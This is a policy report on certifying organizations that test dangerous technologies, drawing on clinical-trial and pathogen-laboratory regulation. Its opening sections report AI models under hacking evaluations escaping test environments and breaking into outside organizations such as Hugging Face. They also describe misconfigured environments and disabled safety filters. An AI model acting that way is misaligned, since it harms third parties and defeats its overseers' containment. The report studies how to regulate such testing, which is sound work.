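# Rules on which organizations may test powerful technologies, and how they could apply to AI developers

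## What it means to approve the tester and not the product

Governments control dangerous technologies partly by approving particular products, such as drugs, vehicles or AI models (artifact approval), and partly by approving an organization, site or person to carry out an activity, whatever product it involves (entity certification). Before certifying an applicant, an authority usually checks its people, facilities, procedures, finances or record (operator vetting). Rules of this kind apply to clinical trials, to laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens and to automated vehicles on public roads. More recently, legislators and researchers have drafted rules that sort AI companies by their characteristics, and some of those rules are now law.

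Regulators vet testers because, before a product's first tests, they can often inspect little besides the organization that wants to run them. A regulator needs evidence to approve a product, and much of that evidence comes from tests. The first tests therefore take place while nobody knows the product's properties well, and they can hurt patients, neighbours or other road users before any results are in.

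Two AI developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that they had run into this problem. On July 21, OpenAI said that models it was testing for hacking ability had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, 2026). Nine days later, Anthropic announced that its models had entered the systems of three organizations during similar tests. The company said in a statement that safety testing comes before a model's release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of" (quoted in Chan, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, 2026).

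Much of the danger came from how people set up the tests. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a configuration error in evaluations by Irregular, a cybersecurity firm that tests models for AI developers, let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta compromise real systems. By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models reached the open internet. Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a single outside partner had built all four.

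Testers also tend to handle more dangerous versions of a model than customers buy, because they switch off safeguards to measure its full ability. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, did this in a study described in Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). It gave seven models access to the open internet, disabled some safety filters, and counted 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of the tests. Approval of the finished product would not have covered that configuration. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm from its study, and Xinhua noted in August that the companies' disclosures pointed to no massive data theft or sustained damage. The incidents are good evidence that a test can reach outsiders, but they don't tell us much about how much harm one could do.

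Booth wrote that no law governed the security of these internal deployments or required OpenAI to disclose the breach. The closest was a 2025 California law that requires the largest developers to follow a safety framework covering internal use, but the developers write the framework themselves.

### Most regimes judge both

Few regulatory systems regulate only the organization or only the product. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that a company that makes, distributes or imports medical devices in the United States must register both itself and the devices with the Food and Drug Administration. Registration is lighter than approval, since it only has to make the firm and the device known to the agency, but covering both is typical. States, for example, register cars and license drivers. Nuclear regulation focuses more on the operator.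 Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, list site-specific operating licences, continuous inspections, security clearances for personnel and formal training for operators.

US law regulates many banks and insurers as firms, while most of its drug rules apply to individual drugs. Ball and Ramakrishnan think advanced AI is closer to banking. But drug law also needs rules on who may give an untested compound to people, and those rules partly concern doctors and the companies that hire them. Proposals for AI also combine the two approaches. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors examine both a developer's systems and its practices, using information that the developer keeps from the public.

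Certification also gives the state a different penalty. Registers of lawyers, doctors and securities brokers control who may practise, and Hadfield observes that they also let the state punish misconduct by taking the registration away. Withdrawing a firm's certification stops everything the firm does under it, including work on products that nobody has examined yet, while withdrawing a product's approval stops only that product.

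### Permission to start, and duties that come with size

An entry condition is a requirement that an organization must meet before it is permitted to begin an activity, such as testing. A regulatory trigger is a characteristic, such as revenue or spending, that subjects an organization to certain duties without requiring it to get permission to operate. Debates about AI often confuse the two because both single out companies and both can be called "regulating the developer".

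A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators rely on proxies, mainly training compute. This is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). California's *SB 53* (State of California, 2025) sets its compute trigger at 10^26 operations, which would take about three years on a machine performing a billion billion operations per second. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) calls training compute a workable proxy for the frontier and adds that definitions will have to follow capabilities as they change.

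Under SB 53, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more computing power than that. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. Smaller frontier developers don't have these duties, though some lighter ones still apply. Neither kind of developer needs anyone's permission to train or test a model.

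Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger is spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. Their approach, which they call entity-based regulation, does not necessarily mean licensing, because the trigger determines only which companies the law covers. Those companies' obligations could range from disclosure to nuclear-style oversight, and Ball and Ramakrishnan do not choose between these.

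Confusing a regulatory trigger with an entry condition matters because a $500 million revenue threshold exempts a start-up with less revenue from the heavier duties when used as a trigger, but would bar it from entering if used as an entry condition.

Some schemes are hard to classify. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national registry for the most advanced AI models. A developer would have to register a model before deploying it in the country, so registration would be a condition of entering the market. But the developer would only have to disclose facts about the model, such as its size, its training data and the tests already done. The model would not have to meet any standard, so it could hardly fail to qualify. The government could still halt its deployment later by suspending the registration, because commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered.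 Any developer could still test its own model before deploying it.

### What vetting looks at

Regimes that vet operators use a fairly stable set of criteria, each a proxy for something the regulator cannot observe in advance.

| Criterion | What an authority checks | What it is meant to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Personnel background | Identity, criminal history, security clearance | Whether an insider will steal, leak or sabotage |
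| Technical competence | Training, qualifications, demonstrated expertise | Whether staff will recognize a hazard and respond correctly |
| Facilities | Physical and digital containment | Whether a failure will stay inside the test site |
| Procedures | Written protocols, monitoring, emergency plans | Whether staff will take care when no inspector is present |
| Financial responsibility | Insurance, bonds, assets | Whether victims will receive compensation |
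| Past record | Earlier tests, accidents, violations | Whether the organization will behave as it did before |
| Size | Revenue, spending, computing power | How much harm the activity could do, and what costs the organization can bear |

Several of these predict less than they seem to. Insurance compensates victims but may not make the tester more careful unless the insurer charges careless clients more. Size is also a poor guide to care. OpenAI and Anthropic have money and expertise that few rivals can match, and their tests still reached outsiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for a spending threshold because they want to direct scarce regulatory attention to the few firms doing the most advanced work and leave small firms alone. Their argument doesn't depend on whether big firms are more careful.

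Past record is an imperfect basis for approving testers, because newcomers have no record and an established firm's record depends on how hard it has looked for incidents. Chan reported that Anthropic found its first three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, and that two of the affected organizations told the company they had not previously detected anything. Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the same flaw had affected other clients. A regulator that only counted disclosed incidents would rate a company lower for having searched.

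### Three kinds of tester

"Testing" an AI model covers work by quite different organizations, and the criteria above do not matter equally for all of them.

A developer testing its own system has the fullest access and handles the model in its least finished state. Vetting the developer mostly means checking its containment and monitoring. In July 2026 an OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default. The developer also has a commercial interest in the result, so its tests cannot be independent, however well it runs them.

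Outside organizations given a model before its general release usually use it for their own work, such as searching their software for flaws. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reported that about 200 firms had such access to Anthropic's Mythos model under a program called Project Glasswing, though a single press report is weak evidence for the figure. A recipient needs to keep the model secure and not misuse it, but it doesn't need to be impartial.

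An independent evaluator tests a model to report on it to somebody else, and must be competent, secure and impartial. Security matters because giving an evaluator access to a model creates risks. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, drew on 39 experts to match types of access to the risks each creates. Impartiality is hard to achieve. For example, Anthropic conducted its July review with Irregular, the firm whose test environments were at issue.

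Developers mostly choose their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says its member firms adjust the timing and depth of outside assessments according to several factors, including the assessor's qualifications. Governments and professional bodies are beginning to certify testers. Singapore has announced an accreditation programme for firms that test AI systems, due to start in the third quarter of 2026, according to GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026). CREST, which accredits cybersecurity companies, launched its own programme in August, and Tarre's *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (2026) explains that buyers had lacked a recognized way to judge a tester's expertise. Both programmes are entity certification without an entry condition. They help customers choose a tester, and neither report mentions a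 ban on testing without accreditation. Illinois has gone further for one task, auditing. From 2028, large frontier developers there must hire an auditor each year. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier models, be independent, and have no financial conflicts.

The law's requirements can depend on the kind of tester. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model, but "deploy" excludes giving the model to a third party primarily to develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore give an unreleased model to an evaluator without publishing a report. Giving the same model early to a firm that wants to use it would seem to count as deployment and require a report.

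This approach assumes that the developer controls who has the model, which is not true of open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, so anyone can copy, run and modify the model. Meta's Llama models are a well-known example, although Hadfield notes that developers of such models often keep the training data and methods secret. After publication, everyone who downloads the weights is a potential tester, and certifying the developer no longer limits who runs the next experiment.

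### Careless operators and protected incumbents

Two concerns conflict in the design of these rules. The first is that a careless operator imposes risks on people who never agreed to the test. Konstantinos Gkoutzis, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, raised this concern about the Hugging Face breach, telling Xinhua that the real story was a company failing to contain its own test "and a third party paying for it". On this view, even a few unfit testers are too many, and they should be identified before they start testing.

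The other concern is incumbent entrenchment, where a rule protects established firms by making entry more expensive or impossible for newcomers. Medieval rulers granted guilds the exclusive right to practise a trade, and Hadfield describes how this divided wealth between the guild's members and the ruler. In AI, the concern is also about safety, because small companies and outside researchers also find flaws and build defences. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, drew that lesson from the attack on his company and called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

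California's legislature included both concerns in the opening findings of SB 53. In one finding, it describes tracking the most advanced systems while sparing smaller companies behind the frontier. In another, it concedes that smaller companies' models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law.

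## Clinical trials: who may give an untested drug to people

Almost anyone in the United States can sponsor the first human trial of a new drug. The rules require review of the drug, the trial plan and the doctors, but very little review of the sponsor. Britain and France also approve the sites where early trials take place. Both countries have had a disastrous first-in-human trial since 2006, and the official inquiries help to show which problems site approval can detect and which it can't.

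### How a first trial begins in the United States

A company that wants to give a new drug to people files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and becomes the trial's sponsor, the party that initiates the trial and takes responsibility for it. The federal rules, eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* (1987, since amended), allow a drug company, a university, a government agency or an individual to be a sponsor. They set no minimum for staff, money or earlier trials. On the cover sheet, the sponsor gives its name and contact details, and names the people who will monitor the trial and evaluate safety information.

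Most of the application describes the drug, including its chemistry, manufacture, animal study results and any earlier use in people. The sponsor must also identify whoever concluded from the animal studies that a human trial would be reasonably safe, and state their qualifications. The application includes a protocol, the written plan for the trial, which covers the number of participants, the doses and the safety monitoring. It also gives the name and address of each research facility and the qualifications of each investigator, the person who runs the trial at a site. The FDA does not have to visit or approve the facility before the trial starts.

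The agency then has 30 days to object. If it raises no objection, the trial may begin when the period ends, and FDA's *IND Application Procedures* makes clear that no investigator may give anyone the drug before the application takes effect. To stop a trial, the FDA issues an order known as a clinical hold. It can do so before a phase 1 trial, the first stage of human testing, which generally involves 20 to 80 people, if:

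- participants would face an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the investigators lack the training and experience to run the trial;
- the brochure that informs investigators about the drug is misleading or materially incomplete;
- the application contains too little information to assess the risks.

A fifth ground concerns trials for life-threatening diseases that exclude patients because they could have children. None of the grounds concerns the sponsor's size or record. The review is also quick. FDA acknowledged in *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that its reviewers have "little time to decide whether proposed studies should begin".

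An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, must separately approve the trial and keep reviewing it while it runs, to protect the participants' rights, safety and well-being. Investigators may not change the research without the board's approval, except to remove an immediate hazard.

The sponsor chooses the investigators, who must have suitable training and experience. Before an investigator starts, the sponsor must obtain a signed Form FDA 1572, in which the investigator promises to follow the protocol, to conduct or supervise the trial personally, to obtain informed consent and to report harmful effects to the sponsor. The form also names the hospital or other facility, the laboratories and the ethics board. Once a trial is under way, the sponsor can add an investigator, ship the drug and tell the FDA up to 30 days later. Much of the operator vetting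 in an American trial is therefore done privately, by the sponsor. If an investigator breaks the rules, the sponsor must get the investigator to comply or stop supplying the drug.

The FDA's own checks on investigators mostly come later. Its officials may inspect, copy and verify trial records. If they find that an investigator has repeatedly or deliberately broken the rules or submitted false information, the agency can begin disqualification under section 312.70. It first sends a written notice, and the investigator may respond in writing or at an informal conference. If the agency rejects the explanation, the investigator can have a hearing, and the FDA commissioner then decides whether to disqualify them.

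A disqualified investigator can no longer receive experimental drugs or conduct any clinical trial that supports an application for a product the FDA regulates, including medical devices and tobacco products. The FDA also examines earlier applications that used the investigator's data, and withdraws a product's approval if the remaining data cannot justify it. Investigators can regain eligibility by giving the agency adequate assurance that they will follow the rules in the future.

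| Step | Who acts | What it mainly judges |
|---|---|---|
| IND application and 30-day wait | FDA | The drug and the protocol, with a check on the investigators' qualifications |
| Ethics review | Institutional review board | The protocol and the protection of participants |
| Selection and Form FDA 1572 | Sponsor | The investigator |
| Inspection | FDA | Conduct, as the trial's records show it |
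| Disqualification | FDA commissioner | The investigator's past conduct |

The rules on investigational drugs contain no matching procedure for banning a sponsor. If a company hides side effects or files false information, the FDA can terminate the IND, which ends the trials under it but leaves the company's other applications in force.

### TGN1412 and the accreditation of British trial units

On March 13, 2006, six healthy volunteers in London received TGN1412, an antibody that activates immune cells and had never been given to people. All six had life-threatening reactions, while two volunteers who received a placebo did not (The Scientist, *Drug effect blamed in UK trial*). The six suffered multiorgan failure (*Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested*).

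Parexel, a contract research organization (a company that carries out trials for sponsors), ran the trial for the sponsor, TeGenero. The trial took place at Parexel's research unit at Northwick Park Hospital, according to *Further lessons from the TGN1412 tragedy*.

Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) investigated the adverse events and concluded that the drug had caused them, according to *Inquiry into adverse events in trial blames drug, not study design*. The government then appointed a group of scientists under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to recommend changes. PharmaTimes' *Final ESG report recommends new safeguards for first-in-man trials* highlighted the group's recommendations on cautious dosing, information sharing and regulators' access to independent experts.

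CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials* reports that the group recommended giving the first dose of such a drug to one person only, then waiting long enough for reactions to develop before giving it to anyone else. This would probably have spared five of the six volunteers. They needed intensive care within hours (Royal Statistical Society, 2007), so even a one-day wait would have revealed the danger. But this precaution belongs in the trial protocol, so certifying Parexel's unit would not have added it unless the certifier also required the unit to challenge its clients' protocols.

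The inquiries revealed less about how well the unit performed. In Chemistry World's *Experts release interim report on UK clinical trials*, a critic named Glover complained that Duff's group had concentrated on scientific questions and said the trial itself still needed investigation.

Duff's group also recommended voluntary accreditation for organizations that run phase 1 trials, and the MHRA introduced it in April 2008. The MHRA's *Phase I Accreditation Scheme Requirements* (2025) explains that the agency did so because inspectors could enforce only the clinical trial regulations and could only make recommendations about many other aspects of how a unit worked. Applicants now submit their floor plans, procedures and key staff's qualifications, and then undergo a wider inspection.

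Many of the criteria deal with medical emergencies. A unit needs an arrangement with a local hospital, a resuscitation trolley in each main area and bathroom doors that staff can open from outside. Staff who have contact with participants must rehearse an emergency at least once a year. The MHRA expects the doctor in charge of a first-in-human trial to have phase 1 experience and a postgraduate qualification in a field such as clinical pharmacology. Its guidance makes some allowance for very experienced doctors who lack the full set of qualifications.

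These requirements limit the damage after a drug has hurt someone. Another requirement more directly addresses the cause of the 2006 disaster. The unit must assess the risks of each trial independently of the sponsor, including the starting dose and any plan to raise it, so a second organization has a duty to question the sponsor's judgement.

Units may run phase 1 trials without accreditation, although ethics committees take its absence into account and may assess the site themselves. If the MHRA suspends a unit's accreditation, the unit may continue to recruit and treat participants, but it must inform its sponsors and relevant ethics committees. The scheme therefore depends on sponsors and ethics committees giving weight to accreditation.

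### An authorized site in Rennes

In France, private organizations that conduct medical research need official authorization for the research site, according to IGAS (2016), the government inspectorate for social affairs. A regional health agency grants it for sites outside places of care.

Biotrial, a French contract research organization, held such an authorization for its site in Rennes when a volunteer died after a trial there in January 2016. Two inspectors reviewed how it had qualified (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016, *Enquête sur des incidents graves survenus dans le cadre de la réalisation*). The regional agency had checked five requirements: access to emergency care, confidential data storage, technical conditions and staff qualifications, pharmaceutical expertise, and suitable premises, equipment and staff for handling experimental drugs. Biotrial met all five. The site had medical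 cover around the clock and was less than a kilometre from the university hospital. It had also passed two inspections by the national medicines agency, ANSM, in late 2014.

The drug, BIA 10-2474, came from the Portuguese company BIAL. It blocks an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance in the body that resembles the active compounds in cannabis, and BIAL initially hoped to treat nerve pain with it. ANSM authorized the trial in June 2015 after asking for more information about the drug's purity and its effects on other enzymes. Biotrial first gave single doses of up to 100 mg to successive groups. It then gave new groups 2.5, 5, 10 or 20 mg a day for ten days. No serious adverse effect appeared.

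On January 6, 2016, the next group of eight volunteers started daily dosing, six with 50 mg of the drug and two with a placebo. One fell ill on the fifth day and went into hospital that evening. The next morning, more than ten hours later, Biotrial's staff gave the other seven their sixth dose without asking the hospital about the patient, whose condition had worsened before dawn. Biotrial and BIAL suspended dosing that afternoon. The first patient died, and four others developed serious neurological problems.

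D'Autume and Duhamel identified three major failures:

- Biotrial continued dosing without finding out how the patient was.
- It did not tell the other volunteers what had happened or ask them to confirm their consent.
- Biotrial and BIAL did not formally report the event to ANSM until January 14, three days after they suspended dosing.

The inspectors also held both companies responsible for choosing the 50 mg dose without enough caution. Biotrial strongly disputed the report and said the inspectors had not given it a fair chance to respond, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Biotrial doit fournir un plan d'action*.

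A separate group of scientists studied the cause. ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016) attributes the injuries to the drug, which most likely accumulated in the brain and attached to structures other than its target. Animal tests had shown no sign of this kind of damage, and about ten similar drugs had not caused it. According to CenterWatch's *FDA finds U.S. drugs related to French BIA 10-2474 do not pose*, the FDA later concluded that other drugs in the class did not share this toxicity.

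The dose was a more avoidable problem. Earlier increases in the daily-dose phase had doubled the amount, but the last multiplied it by two and a half. When the companies made that increase, their latest measurements of how the drug moved through the body came from the 10 mg group. About 5 mg already blocked the target enzyme almost completely, so the volunteers were taking roughly ten times as much as the drug's intended effect required. The committee accepted that the protocol complied with the rules, but warned against the "supremacy of rules over common sense and scientific logic".

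No inspection of the site could have shown what the molecule would do. It is less clear whether better vetting could have prevented the dose increase. The protocol left that decision to the investigator and the sponsor jointly, and a British-style duty to assess dosing independently might have led Biotrial to object. But Biotrial had already taken part in the decision and agreed to it, so a certifier would have had to judge the quality of its reasoning as well as confirm that it had a process.

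The failures on the morning of January 11 show a similar limit of site authorization. D'Autume and Duhamel observed that the conditions for authorizing a site cover material matters, such as diplomas and training, and formal ones, such as whether procedures exist. Biotrial could meet these conditions and still give the next dose on schedule. Assessors might have tested for this weakness better with a realistic exercise, such as telling staff that a volunteer had gone into hospital overnight and watching whether they prepared the morning's capsules.

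Site vetting could more easily have caught a gap in Biotrial's agreements with the hospital. These covered emergency transport and intensive care but did not specify what information the two sides could exchange about a volunteer in hospital. An inspector could have noticed this by reading them. The emergency doctors on duty that Sunday evening also had no information about the drug to hand. Better paperwork might not have changed the outcome, since d'Autume and Duhamel said Biotrial had the duty to ask about the patient and saw no fault by the hospital that excused the company.

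Authorization was more useful after the accident, because the government could threaten to withdraw it. The health minister told the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, that she had given Biotrial one month to submit an action plan or lose its authorization. She also required the regional agencies to inspect every authorized trial centre in their regions that year. In Britain, losing accreditation would not by itself have stopped a unit's trials, because accreditation was voluntary.

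These two accidents can't show whether certified sites are safer on average. Duff said that clinical trials in general had an excellent safety record, and d'Autume and Duhamel judged the risks of first-in-human trials to be very low. Disasters are so rare that a country could go years without one under either strict or lenient rules.

### Newcomers and hired competence

Under the American rules in eCFR, a sponsor may transfer any or all of its obligations to a contract research organization, so a sponsor without experience can hire a company that has it. The two must describe the transfer in writing, and the sponsor keeps any duty they leave out of a partial transfer. A contractor that fails to carry out a duty it has accepted faces the same regulatory action as a sponsor. A start-up with one compound and a few employees can therefore sponsor a trial lawfully.

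Other provisions also help sponsors. A sponsor can rely on technical information in another company's file if that company agrees in writing. It can ask the FDA to waive a requirement if the waiver would not put participants at significant and unreasonable risk. Sponsors of drugs for life-threatening or severely debilitating illnesses can ask to meet with the FDA before filing to agree on the animal studies they will need.

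Small companies have done well under this system, at least in the early stages. IQVIA, a company that sells health data and trial services, estimated that they were developing about 65% of the drugs in the global pipeline in 2021, up from about a third in 2001. The FDA charges no fee for an IND, so fees don't keep them out of testing. It charges several million dollars to review a marketing application, but a business with fewer than 500 employees can obtain a waiver for its first one.

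Hiring a contractor can also make it unclear who is responsible for what. BIAL delegated the authorization process, data management and monitoring to Biotrial, which was also running the trial as lead investigator and so was monitoring its own work. D'Autume and Duhamel did not list this among the major failures, but they found that the unclear division of duties between the two companies made it harder to alert the authorities quickly. They also described Biotrial as having recognized experience in phase 1 trials, so a rule requiring sponsors to hire an experienced operator would not have excluded it.

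The main international standard for running trials now covers these arrangements in more detail. The International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together regulators and the drug industry, adopted a revision of its good clinical practice guideline, ICH E6(R3), in January 2025. As before, everyone involved in a trial must have the education, training and experience for their own tasks. The revision uses the broader term "service providers" for contractors and makes the sponsor responsible for assessing their suitability. Staff now need trial-specific training only for tasks that go beyond their usual training and experience. The revision sets no minimum size or track record for the sponsor.

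When regulators vet the trial site, the contractor that runs it can spread the cost of vetting over many clients. This might also suit small AI developers. But it makes opening a new trial unit harder. In Britain, an applicant for accreditation pays an inspection fee, a set-up fee and a small charge for the certificate. It must also show that it can handle drugs at every level of risk, including those never tested in people. Until 2013, a unit could apply for a standard accreditation that excluded the riskiest first-in-human trials, but the MHRA has since merged it with the higher level. A new British unit can take on trials while it works towards the certificate, but a private French unit outside a place of care needs authorization before its first volunteer arrives.

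## Dangerous pathogens: registering laboratories and clearing their staff

A laboratory in the United States needs a federal certificate before it may keep anthrax, Ebola virus or any other item on the government's list of select agents. These are biological agents and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service issue the certificates through the Federal Select Agent Program, which they run jointly. The program vets operators more thoroughly than the rules on clinical trials require. It examines the site, the private owners, everyone with access to a pathogen and the laboratory's written plans. Certificates last at most three years.

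### From controlling shipments to controlling possession

In the 1990s Congress became concerned about how easily people could obtain disease-causing agents, according to *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation*. Section 511 of a 1996 antiterrorism law therefore required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous agents and set procedures for transferring them. The resulting rule covered shipments, so a laboratory that already held a listed agent and never shipped it was largely unaffected.

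In autumn 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*, the USA PATRIOT Act, which became law that October, addressed possession of select agents for the first time and barred certain "restricted persons" from access. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then created the present system, in which a laboratory must register to possess or use an agent as well as to transfer it.

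### One laboratory's application

Suppose a small company wants to develop a vaccine against tularemia, which is caused by the bacterium *Francisella tularensis*. The bacterium is in Tier 1, the group of select agents whose misuse would pose the greatest risk. The company applies to the CDC under part 73 of title 42 of the federal regulations.

The certificate will cover one physical location, which can be a room, a building or a group of buildings. It also lists specific agents and activities, according to eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments*. If the company later wants to study a second select agent or begin a new kind of work, it must first obtain an amendment. It must also comply with the rules for every agent on its certificate, including any it doesn't possess. A newcomer must therefore pay for compliance before it can obtain the bacterium, because a supplier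 may ship a select agent only to a recipient registered for it, and the government must authorize the shipment in advance.

Part 73 sets no minimum for revenue, number of employees or earlier work with pathogens, but private companies and their owners must pass a federal security check. "Owners" here includes managers responsible for the agents or for the people who handle them. Government agencies and public universities are exempt from this check, although their laboratory staff must still pass it.

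Some laboratories don't have to register. A hospital laboratory that finds *Francisella tularensis* in a patient's sample must report it immediately and, within seven days, destroy it or transfer it to a registered laboratory. HHS can also exempt an experimental product that contains a select agent while researchers use it in an authorized investigation, such as a clinical trial.

The program mainly approves operators, but even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for a few of the most worrying experiments. For example, it needs approval to make a select agent resistant to a drug if the agent isn't known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make the disease harder to control.

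### Clearing the staff

Nobody may have access to a select agent without federal approval, which requires an FBI security risk assessment. "Access" includes the ability to gain possession of an agent, so a cleaner who could open the freezer needs approval or a constant escort.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* describes the procedure. The laboratory names the employee in its application and receives an identifying number for that person. The employee completes a form, a designated official at the laboratory reviews and signs it, and the laboratory sends it to the FBI with two sets of fingerprints. The FBI then searches electronic records for grounds to refuse access. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* lists the categories of restricted person, who include anyone who:

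- has a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or is under indictment for one;
- is a fugitive or uses controlled drugs unlawfully;
- is in the country unlawfully, or is a citizen of a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism and is not a permanent US resident;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces;
- has been committed to a mental institution or found mentally incompetent by a court or similar authority.

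The program must refuse access to restricted persons. It may also refuse people whom law enforcement or intelligence agencies reasonably suspect of terrorism or of working for a foreign power. Approval lasts up to three years, and the program can cancel it earlier.

This check covers a person's legal status and recorded past, but not their skill or state of mind. The laboratory must ensure that staff have suitable education, training or experience. If it holds Tier 1 agents, it must also judge each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards, partly through employees' reports about themselves and their colleagues. The government relies on the employer for much of the vetting, as the FDA relies on sponsors to choose investigators. Anyone designing staff clearance for AI laboratories would have to decide how to divide vetting between the government and the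 employer.

### The responsible official, the plans and the drills

Each laboratory must appoint a responsible official, who also needs FBI clearance. The official must have the authority to act for the organization and be on site often enough to ensure compliance and respond to incidents. The official arranges an internal inspection of every registered space each year and documents the correction of any problems. If the official leaves, the laboratory may keep working with its agents only if it appoints an approved replacement.

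The requirement to appoint an official gives the government one identifiable person to deal with, but an employer can still choose someone without real power. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Regulatory Guidance* gives examples of what inspectors may find, including violations that follow when senior leaders fail to appoint an official with authority to act for the organization. Other examples include poor training and unreported releases.

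The vaccine company must also write a security plan covering theft and unauthorized access, a biosafety plan covering containment, and an incident response plan covering emergencies from spills to bomb threats. For a Tier 1 agent, the security plan must include at least three physical barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must delay an intruder until they do. Laboratories that hold smallpox virus face stricter rules, which don't apply to the company because it works on tularemia. These rules include a fourth barrier and Top Secret clearance for anyone with unescorted access, and only a few facilities could meet them.

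According to the eCFR, laboratories must test each plan with a drill or exercise at least once a year, record any problems and revise the plan if necessary. A realistic drill could expose the kind of weakness that site authorization missed in Rennes. But laboratories design their own drills, so inspectors would need to judge how good the drills are.

### Inspection and suspension

The government may inspect the site before issuing a certificate, and may later inspect it without notice and copy records. It can suspend or revoke registration if a laboratory breaks the rules, if an owner or the responsible official becomes a restricted person, or to protect public health and safety. The laboratory must then immediately stop using the affected agents and secure them. It can appeal within 30 days, but a revocation stays in force until the government makes a final decision. This penalty is much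 more severe than a British trial unit's loss of accreditation.

The annual report for 2024 from the Federal Select Agent Program, released in September 2025, gives these figures:

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered entities | 230 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Active individual security risk assessments | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |
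| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

Eight of the nine losses were record-keeping errors, and the laboratory recovered the material lost in the ninth. None of the releases caused illness, death or spread outside a laboratory. The number of releases looks high because laboratories must report any worker exposure and any escape past the primary barriers, such as a spill inside the containment area. Universities made up 36% of registered entities, and commercial organizations made up 17% (about 39 organizations).

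These results are encouraging, but they depend heavily on laboratories detecting and reporting their own problems. Theft is especially hard to detect because a thief could take a trace of bacteria from a vial, grow more elsewhere and leave the inventory unchanged. The figures also don't measure how many accidents or thefts the program prevented. The 18 people denied access may have been dangerous, or they may have had old convictions unrelated to biology.

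### Failures inside approved institutions

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist with a security clearance, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. Ivins worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges, so he was never tried. The Justice Department closed the investigation in 2010 and maintained that he had acted alone. A National Research Council committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence by itself could not establish where the anthrax in the letters had come from.

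If the FBI was right, its current records check would probably not have stopped Ivins. A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later reviewed his medical records and found a long history of mental illness that should have disqualified him from a clearance. The panel said the Army could have discovered this by following up on information available to it. But psychiatric treatment alone does not make someone a restricted person, and Ivins seems to have had no conviction or commitment on his record in 2001 that would have made him one. He was still working at the institute years after the FBI checks began.

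The suitability assessments for Tier 1 agents are better designed to identify such a person. The government created Tier 1 under a 2010 executive order and added the assessments to the regulations in 2012. The assessments could catch warning signs that don't appear in a criminal record, but only if colleagues and supervisors report somebody they know and may like. The assessments might also discourage scientists from seeking treatment for fear of losing their jobs.

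Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, accidentally sent live anthrax spores to other laboratories over about a decade. Dugway irradiated the spores to kill them, then shipped them for research and for testing detection equipment. In May 2015 a private laboratory in Maryland found that some of the spores it had received could still grow. A Defense Department review that July counted 86 laboratories, in the United States and seven other countries, that had received live spores from Dugway. No one at these laboratories is known to have fallen ill.

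The radiation had not killed every spore, and Dugway's tests had missed the live ones. The Defense Department's reviewers noted that laboratories lacked validated standards for killing the spores and checking that they were dead. Dugway's registration and staff clearances could not make up for a faulty method. The rules did not require laboratories to register to receive dead spores, so Dugway's mistake left some recipients holding live anthrax without the security or training that the program requires.

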